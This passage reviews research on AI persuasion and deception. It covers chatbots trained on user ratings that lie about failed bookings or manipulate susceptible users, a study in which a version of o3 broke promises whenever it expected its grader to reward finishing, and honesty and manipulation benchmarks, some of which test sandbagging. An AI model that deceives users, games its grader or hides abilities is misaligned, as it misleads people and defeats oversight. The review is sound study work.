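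Such behaviour would be easy to miss. If 2% of users were susceptible, a developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to distinguish the chatbot trained with that share of susceptible users from the original model.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the most obvious way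 to avoid a bad rating, but users still disliked hearing about errors.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what such ratings would teach a model, but not how many real people give them. Williams and colleagues didn't train on real users, which they say would have been costly and possibly unethical. They cited Wen and colleagues' human evaluators as support for their own results, but that support is now weaker.

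### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Businesses have a further reason to train models on people's reactions, because their competitors can too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this pressure with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. An audience of 20 simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to remain truthful.

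Another language model then checked the messages for false or unsupported claims. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Model and task | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales pitches | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, election statements | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama, election statements | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
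| Qwen, news posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama, news posts | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound much larger. The rise in false news posts from 1.7% to 4.8% is given as "188.6% more disinformation". The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the paper's tables these figures come from different versions of the training.

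Truthfulness fell in most cases, but Llama's news posts became more accurate as they became more popular. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar details instead of by biography, false claims in election statements did not increase on average, and only one of the four trained versions produced more false news posts. Misleading sales pitches increased more consistently, though still by a small amount.

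The falsehoods also seem to have contributed little to the models' success. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and the other from the version trained on winners and comments. People preferred the trained model's description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But training had raised the share of misleading descriptions by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain a 6-point advantage. The trained model must have won mostly through wording, emphasis or other changes that the check for false claims did not count.

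Pitches for a watch case show how such errors can arise. The original model's pitch didn't say what the case was made of. One trained version mentioned "high-quality materials", and the other described soft, flexible silicone, a material the product description didn't mention. Specific details make a pitch more appealing, and a model that has used all the true ones can still invent plausible ones.

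### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this subject, three studies in which British adults had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with chatbots about real political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

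They then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims the chatbots made. Its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways to make the models more persuasive. In one, they instructed the model to focus on facts and evidence. In another, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would change the participant's opinion most. The researchers also trained models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first study. Finally, they compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released about seven months apart, with different later training. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

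| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (newer GPT-4o); −10 and −14 (GPT-4.5, in two studies) |
| Reward model choosing replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Every method that clearly increased persuasion also reduced accuracy, and the one that improved accuracy made no clear difference to persuasion. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that training on the most persuasive exchanges made the chatbots more persuasive, but it was the reward model that increased persuasion, and the gain from imitating those exchanges was too small to distinguish from chance.

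Other methods had smaller effects. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. When the researchers gave models the same later training, the larger ones were also more accurate, so a model can be more persuasive without being less accurate.

The persuasive methods all led the models to make more factual claims. Across the eight strategies that the researchers tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. According to Science News, David Rand, one of the researchers, attributes the loss of accuracy to the fact that models that must produce a great many facts eventually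 run out of good ones.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

If Rand is right, the falsehoods are a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the models persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more false claims than when told to use facts, but it was no more persuasive (0.7 points less, which could be chance). Across all conditions, models that made more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

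The fabrication test was weak because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. With so few extra false claims, even a large effect from each would be hard to detect. The broader comparison is more useful, but it suggests only that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, and they may be just as persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. If each of those almost seven false claims added 0.3 points, together they would account for about 2 of the 15.9 points.

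Falsehoods probably help a persuader more when few true claims support the position. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by more than half. Most of those theories were false, whereas someone arguing about tax or immigration can usually find real evidence for either side.

It is also uncertain how much of this influence depends on conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in its American studies. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate is more precise because their studies were much larger, but the two teams also used different issues and formats.

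After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The participants were paid, though, and unpaid people may not spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature*, tested chatbots that argued for opposing candidates under the same rules in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The figures here come from Science News. More than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that argued for one of them. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him, and Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots arguing for the less favoured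 candidate moved opinions by about 10 points.

The chatbots' instructions required them to be truthful, and they were mostly accurate, but those that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Rand told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that this was true across countries and models, and especially of the pro-Trump chatbot. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute the difference to imbalances in what the models "know".

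In the United States, the less accurate chatbot was also the more persuasive one, but this doesn't show that its false claims were responsible. It talked to Harris supporters, while the other chatbot talked to Trump supporters, who may have been harder to persuade for other reasons. In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, a referee of an early American version of the study noted that accuracy did not go with persuasive success, and suggested an experiment that would add or remove misinformation.

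The referee also doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale would matter much in a presidential election. Few participants changed how they planned to vote, and about two-thirds of the effect on American participants had disappeared a month later. Participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, which may have made them warier. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased.

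### Models that aim to please their grader

In the experiments so far, a model could mislead people simply because misleading answers had earned high scores. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) will reward and providing it. This strategy is hard to detect because a model that follows it behaves just like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty.

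*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell whether a model aims to please its grader or to follow its developers' wishes. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task in which the model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could finish only by breaking it. The first copy would be more honest than the second if the model aimed only to follow its developers' wishes, and less honest if it aimed to please its grader.

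They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward, and it often stated this in its written reasoning. It already broke close to 87% of its promises before it saw any documents, so the documents had a large effect only when they said that the grader rewards honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided with the grader more often on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. They showed no similar increase in siding with users over developers, or the reverse. The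 extra training therefore seems to have made them more sensitive to the grader in particular, although the strength of the trend varied between tests.

Højmark and colleagues did not test the finished version of o3, and their experiment did not lead anyone to believe something false about the world. The result matters for persuasion because a model that aims to please its grader will be honest only where it expects honesty to be rewarded. If it learns that its rating depends on convincing a user who can't check the facts, it may apply the same strategy to that user.

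### Deception or indifference to truth

In many of these experiments, the model was rewarded only for being convincing, so it seems more natural to call it indifferent to truth than deceptive. Wen and colleagues' story model is a clear example. Usually it had no access to the information it needed, so it couldn't have been hiding the right answer. Hackenburg and colleagues' results also fit this description, since their models seem to have added false claims when they needed more material, and those claims worked no better than true ones. Some errors may not even show indifference to truth. A chatbot that repeats a false claim common among a candidate's supporters may have learned it as a fact.

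Ignorance can't explain the booking chatbot's falsehood, because the chatbot received an error message and still told the user that the booking had succeeded. Ignorance also can't explain why the therapy chatbot gave good advice to most people and bad advice to those who would reward it. Williams and colleagues also found written reasoning in which the therapy chatbot planned to manipulate users, usually for their own supposed good, but they caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. The chatbot might have learned which replies earn a thumbs-up without representing what the user would believe.

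The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied had no stable preference for honesty. It kept or broke promises according to what it expected the grader to reward, not at random or out of confusion.

A system that is indifferent to the truth can still be deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition, which covers any system that regularly causes false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth. The booking chatbot clearly qualifies, as does a model that has learned to invent evidence because doing so wins approval, even if it cannot identify the right answer. An error that the reward did nothing to encourage does not count as deception. The difference between a liar and an indifferent persuader may not matter much to the person who has been misled.

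It does matter for prevention. An indifferent model will tell the truth when doing so earns a higher reward, so developers can improve it by giving it better information and graders the means to check its answers. This is roughly what happened when Chandna and colleagues restored the missing stories. When the truth is unwelcome, as with a failed booking, better information won't help, and developers have to stop basing the reward on the user's immediate reaction.

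The difference also affects whether lie detectors will work. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. Earlier researchers had used it to identify, with almost perfect accuracy, faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On Wen and colleagues' own model, which had received no such training, it did little better than guessing. This may be because the model had no internal representation that its answers were wrong, so there was nothing for the method to detect.

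## Tests that use no human subjects

Wen and colleagues' lie detector read a model's internal activity, but most tests without human subjects look only at the text a model writes, and another language model usually grades it. These tests are quick and cheap. Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people to study one model, while an automated test can take ten minutes to half an hour per model, so researchers can repeat it whenever a company releases a new version.

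Some falsehoods are also too harmful to try on anyone. Researchers can't, for example, try to talk volunteers into joining a terrorist group. Simulation also allows more freedom in milder cases. Akbulut and colleagues note that without real participants, they could instruct a chatbot to behave more aggressively than would have been acceptable in their human studies.

These tests can measure propensity fairly directly, but because no one is there to be persuaded, they can only estimate efficacy by guessing how a person would have reacted.

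### Counting attempts to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which measures how often models try to persuade, whether or not they succeed. It covers 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as violence and human trafficking. Language models wrote the statements and the researchers checked them. Ordinary models tend to refuse to write the harmful ones, so the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to remove its safeguards.

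Each test runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o plays a simulated user who rates the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100, and writes a message explaining why they disagree.
2. The model being tested has instructions to persuade this user that the statement is right, "as if your life depends on it". The two exchange messages for three rounds.
3. GPT-4o, now acting as a judge, decides whether each of the persuader's messages attempted to persuade. A smaller model checks for refusals.

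Every model argued for harmless statements. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 statements about harmful acts, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. The paper also reports attempt rates of 64% and 69% for GPT-4o, apparently from separate runs, so small differences between models mean little. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards raised the rate to between 93% and 100%, depending on the type of harm.

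In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that airliners secretly spray chemicals to control the population. It cited rainwater samples with abnormal levels of aluminium, strontium and barium, the same three metals that GPT-4o had cited to Costello and colleagues' chemtrail participant. The judge counted this as an attempt to persuade, but it would have counted a weak, honest argument too, so the test doesn't measure lying or manipulation. The simulated user later agreed that powerful groups can run secret operations, but this didn't affect the score.

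The refusal checker also rated the chemtrail message 5 out of 5 for how convincing it was. This is very weak evidence that the message would persuade people, because the checker had instructions to choose the higher score when in doubt.

The evaluation measures how readily a model tries to persuade when instructed to, which is close to measuring compliance. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model that obeys an open request to argue for escaping human control differs from one that slowly wins a user's trust for reasons of its own. A low score is reassuring only about the first kind of behaviour.

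The score also depends on settings that have little to do with a model's character. In their 2026 update, Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful statements when set to reason briefly, but on about 25% when set to reason at length. Removing the sentence about a research study and the one about the model's life depending on it left the rate at 75%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every reasoning setting.

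The speed of these tests makes up for some of their weaknesses. Google changed Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while Kowal and colleagues were developing their test, and the researchers ran it on all three versions, which would have been hard to do as quickly with volunteers. After they told Google about the high rates of attempted persuasion in the May 2025 version, the rate in the next release was about 50 percentage points lower for two kinds of harmful act.

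In a five-week course project in 2026, Begmuratov ran the conspiracy statements on four models that anyone can download, and the models attempted persuasion 85% to 100% of the time. He also found that small models' safety training worked less well in Uzbek, so a model that passes in English may fail in other languages.

### How far to trust the judge

Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common way to allow for this, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that two raters achieve. Here it was 0.66, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 53% of the time:

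(0.84 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.66

The researchers made the sample harder than the real test by leaving out refusals and, where possible, drawing one attempt and one non-attempt for each combination of model, round and type of statement. But they discussed borderline cases beforehand, using the same definition as the judge, which probably made agreement easier.

The average obscures the judge's weakness on harmful statements. The judge matched the three researchers' verdict on these only 77% of the time, even though the researchers agreed with one another more on them than on any other category except harmless opinions, where agreement was about the same. The judge did about as well on harmless facts, but the researchers agreed little with one another on those. So the judge is least dependable where people find the answer fairly clear and mistakes matter most.

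Kowal and colleagues had five different models judge the same GPT-4o conversations about harmful acts, and the attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%, which supports the broad conclusion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user instead, the range was 57% to 74%, and GPT-4o refused 19% of the time rather than 28%. That difference of nine refusals in 100 could be chance, but a user's first message may also affect whether a model refuses.

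Judges are much worse at measuring how hard a model tries to persuade. The researchers told GPT-4o how much effort to make and asked the judge to identify the level. It was right 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three, and 2% with 100, where guessing would give 1%. On the 100-level scale, the judge kept choosing certain numbers, such as 85, so a score of 85 gives almost no information about persuasive effort.

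Manipulation is even harder to label than persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues asked experts to label a few difficult replies for cues such as appeals to guilt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with the judge model was 0.15, and their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below zero. The researchers count this in the judge's favour, but agreement as low as 0.15 suggests that people don't share a clear idea of what counts as manipulation in borderline cases, which a better judge model can't fix.

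### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

A quiz can show that a model's answer is false, but not whether the model lied or didn't know the answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two by asking a model about the same fact with and without a reason to lie.

One fact the researchers use is the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false figure would be useful, such as writing a press statement for someone who wants poverty to look low. Separately, they ask the model three times, in neutral terms, for the poverty rate. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

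Suppose a model consistently gives 11.4% when asked neutrally but writes 4% in the press statement. MASK counts this as a lie. If the model gives 9% both times, it is wrong but honest. A judge model extracts the figure from each answer, and a simple program compares the figures. MASK doesn't count a lie if the neutral answers conflict or the model avoids giving a figure under pressure.

Ren and colleagues applied this to 1,500 examples. The table shows some of their results as percentages. All the models in it date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

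| Model | Lied | Answered honestly under pressure | Lied at least once in ten tries | Had correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0 | 21.6 | 44.9 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least of all the models tested, but it gave an honest answer only 13.9% of the time. It often had no consistent belief to contradict. The benchmark's headline honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so ignorance and evasion both raise it. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have similar headline scores, although Claude told the truth more than twice as often.

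This affects one of the paper's main findings, that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more. When Ren and colleagues left out cases where a model had no belief, larger models still lied more, but the relationship was weaker. The relationship disappeared when they also counted a lie if one appeared in any of ten tries. These results weaken the evidence that honesty declines with size, but they give no reason to expect it to improve.

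The lie rates also don't measure how often people encounter lies in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to tempt models into lying, and one of their filters kept only examples that had drawn a dishonest response. The rates are more useful for comparing models under the same pressure.

There is decent evidence that MASK picks up something like lying. A manual check of 150 examples matched the automated result 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its answer had been truthful, and its reports agreed with MASK in 83.6% of clear cases. But GPT-4o could identify a false answer by rereading it, so these reports don't establish that it represented the answer as false while writing it.

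MASK measures a model's propensity to lie under pressure and involves no readers who could be deceived. It also covers only explicit falsehoods. A press statement saying that poverty "remains well below its historical peak" without giving a figure would count as an evasion rather than a lie, even if it left readers with the wrong impression. The conspiracy experiments suggest that a persuader can do considerable damage by misleading people without stating explicit falsehoods.

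### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if a prompt looks like a test. Ren and colleagues avoided names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company" for this reason, and had people write the pressure prompts. They also left out silly requests, such as saying that the Moon is made of cheese. A model that goes along with such a request may be playing a game, and counting its answer as a lie would make it look more dishonest than it is.

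A model that recognises a test can also appear more honest than it is. A model that is honest mainly when it expects a reward for honesty, like the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied, could do well on an honesty benchmark and still mislead users elsewhere. Realistic prompts make this less likely, but a good score alone can't rule it out.

The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation tells models they are in a research study. When Kowal and colleagues replaced this framing with other roles, including a political strategist and a chatbot on a peer-support forum, the attempt rates of GPT-4o and a small Llama model stayed broadly similar. Newer models may be more sensitive to such cues.

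### Other benchmarks for deception and manipulation

Several other benchmarks cover different kinds of misconduct. According to Akbulut and colleagues' review, DarkBench tests single replies for manipulative design, such as flattery and attempts to keep users talking. DeceptionBench examines models' written reasoning in scenarios about health care, the economy and social life. OpenDeception has models play both sides of a conversation in which one may deceive the other. PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks, and how outside pressure changes their behaviour.

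All of these tests measure propensity, which is how often a model tries to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues object that such tests often resemble games or contests between an attacker and a defender, and that manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their view. The second objection is right about efficacy, but a developer may still want to measure propensity.

*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) introduced a different benchmark also called DeceptionBench, with 180 handwritten scenarios. Its categories include flattery, breaking rules to reach a goal, and deliberately underperforming to hide an ability. Much of this has little to do with persuading anyone, so a model's score on one DeceptionBench is weak evidence of how it would do on the other.

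Newer benchmarks have moved towards testing models that do work for people. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) has 120 scenarios from software development, such as testing and maintenance. Each scenario has three versions, one neutral, one offering a reward and one applying pressure, and each version is in both Chinese and English, making 720 test items. Because the rest of the task stays the same, comparing versions can show how much a reward or pressure changes a model's behaviour. Half the scenarios concern "passive" deception, which presumably includes the omissions that MASK leaves out.

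*DecepEval* (2026) uses fictional workplaces, including medical, aviation and financial ones, and isolates the models from real systems. Volunteers gave informed consent and checked records of what the models did, but no one was the target of the deception. The fictional settings make the test safer, but they could give a model more reason to treat the test as fiction.

### Models that play the person being persuaded

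Researchers can use a simulated user to measure something that resembles efficacy. In OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay tests, one model tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word. The results show how well a model persuades other models, and they apply to people only if the simulated target reacts as a person would.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues compared the two in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026). GPT-5 discussed claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with volunteers, who rated their belief after each of its messages. The volunteers fell into two groups of similar size. One hardly moved, finishing about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other moved about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, then drifted back a little.

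Ordinary simulated users did not reproduce these patterns well. A judge model scored how human each conversation and its belief ratings looked, giving the simulations about 65 out of 100 and the real people 80. The simulated users were also too easy to persuade. Even a deliberately naive persuader moved them almost 8 points.

Moore and colleagues then built a simulated user with an explicit set of connected beliefs. For example, someone's view on whether social media makes people stupid might depend partly on whether they think short videos reduce attention span. The simulation splits the persuader's message into separate arguments, updates the probability of each related belief, and then uses a language model to write the reply. This version scored 81, and the naive persuader moved the simulated user about 7 points in the wrong direction.

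The result is promising, but a score slightly above that of real people shows the limits of the measure. The judge was a language model, and a smaller model from the same family had helped run the simulation. Each claim also needs its own network of beliefs, and the researchers had only 27 networks. The choice of simulated user changed which of several leading models looked most persuasive, which is perhaps the most important finding for other studies. A ranking based on one simulator may therefore be wrong for people.

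Researchers can also make a simulated user too stubborn. The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation instructs its simulated user that someone with a strong belief is unlikely to change it quickly. This does no harm there because the score ignores belief change, but it would partly predetermine the result of a test that measured whether persuasion worked. Akbulut and colleagues created four kinds of simulated participant by combining high or low expertise with high or low resistance, and told the less resistant ones that they tended to accept the chatbot's advice. The success rate in such conversations would depend on how many of each kind the researchers included.

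Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants only to study propensity, but even propensity was higher than with real people. When explicitly told to manipulate, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants and 30.3% of its replies to real people. When given only a hidden goal, it used them in 22.3% and 8.8% of replies, respectively. The researchers think the difference probably arose because simulated and real participants converse differently. If they also gave the chatbot more aggressive instructions in the simulations, as the method allowed, those instructions would explain part of the difference.

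Explicit instructions roughly tripled the rate of manipulative cues both in the simulations and in conversations with real participants, and appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common cues in both. Simulated conversations may therefore be good enough to show which instructions make a model more manipulative, but they would have greatly overstated how often people encountered manipulation in this study. Even an accurate rate would be a poor measure of efficacy, as the results with real participants showed.

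A poor simulation does more damage in training than in testing. El and Zou's models, for example, learned whatever won over their simulated audience, whether or not it would work on people.

### Stored arguments and conversations

Researchers can also use things people have already written. OpenAI has used old threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A model writes replies to the original posts, and raters judge how persuasive they are. Nobody on the forum sees the replies, so this method avoids the objections to a later experiment in which researchers posted AI-written arguments there without telling users.

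The person who held the opinion never responds, however. Kowal and colleagues point out that the people judging the arguments didn't write the posts, so a model can't tailor an argument to the person judging it. The ratings are informed guesses about efficacy, since the tests don't measure anyone's beliefs. They also don't measure propensity, because the model was asked to persuade. The model's training data may also have included old public threads, along with the replies that worked.

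Stored conversations include the reactions of real people. PersuasionForGood is a collection of conversations in which one volunteer tried to persuade another to give to charity, with a record of who donated. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used it in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* to compare human persuasion with conversations written by language models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise successful persuasion from a small model's internal activity as it read the conversations.

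The probes best distinguished successful from failed persuasion around the middle of the human conversations, but in the last turn or two of the model-written ones. People began with small talk and ended with goodbyes, whereas the models started persuading at once and usually reached a decision at the end. A test built on model-written conversations could therefore lead researchers to look for persuasion in the wrong part of human ones.

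The probes also made mistakes. In one conversation that ended in a firm refusal, the estimated chance of success rose again when the participants said "Have a nice day!" The labels were uncertain too, because GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about whether a message relied on logic, emotion or credibility (kappa = 0.33). Most of the stored conversations had ended in success, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to write more failures. The probes may therefore have partly detected the difference between human and machine writing.

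PersuasionForGood also contains only human persuaders, who had a good cause and no reason to lie. Researchers who want to learn how people respond when a chatbot misleads them, without setting out to mislead anyone, need records of conversations people have already had with chatbots.

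## Evidence from outside the laboratory

Most records of how people ordinarily use chatbots are held by the companies that run them, and outsiders rarely see these records. The public learns about this use mainly from journalists who question chatbots, company reports on misuse, and lawsuits. These sources can show what a chatbot wrote or what someone used it for, but they have no control groups, so they are much weaker evidence of what happened as a result.

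### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested whether popular chatbots repeat propaganda (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot given this question rejected its premise.

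NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, all with web access. An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, about three-quarters of the chatbots' answers met this standard.

Some of the failures were partial. Asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped before then would have been misinformed.

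NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard favors search, since someone might click on a bad link first, but the chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

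Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The first objection is fair, because the test measures how chatbots handle 15 chosen stories, not how often people encounter propaganda in their answers. NewsGuard had also already investigated these stories. According to NPR, the researcher Morgan Wack has found that AI tools make more errors when reliable sources are scarce, so chatbots would probably do worse on a falsehood that nobody has yet rebutted.

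All the questions were in English, which probably helped too. One was about a petition calling for the Taiwanese president's resignation, and ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin about a similar petition, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited Russian state media to support the claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed. The chatbot also matters. Mediaweek's *Study: Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time.

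It is unclear whether chatbots are improving. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading tools repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before. The failure rate in NPR's test was lower, at about a quarter, but the two results are hard to compare because the tests used different questions, tools and scoring.

Only the people running the test read these answers, so the test can't show whether the answers would have changed anyone's mind. Most of the failures also look like errors rather than attempts to deceive, since a chatbot that repeats a story planted on the web is passing on someone else's deception.

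### Influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

OpenAI can see this problem from the propagandists' side, because some of them use its products. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two groups, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian group worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the group ran a fake research organisation whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The group used ChatGPT to help script audio recordings and forge documents, which it passed off as leaks. Some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

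Most of the time, though, the operators used ChatGPT for office work, mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who profess support for Bandera.

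According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed this operation in Category 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, the highest rating it has given. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not how much AI contributed to it. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the Russians using its models to create campaign material. It also found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are a poor guide to their success.

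AI seems to have mattered more to the Iranian group, which invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of these articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian group would have found it much harder to write such convincing English a few years ago. This is his judgement and not a measurement, but it is plausible. ChatGPT most clearly helped the group deceive editors, who accepted work from the invented journalists.

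ChatGPT also wrote the same group's social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. In August, OpenAI had banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that typical posts in that campaign also got few views. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the think tank's website, 34 were plagiarized from elsewhere on the internet.

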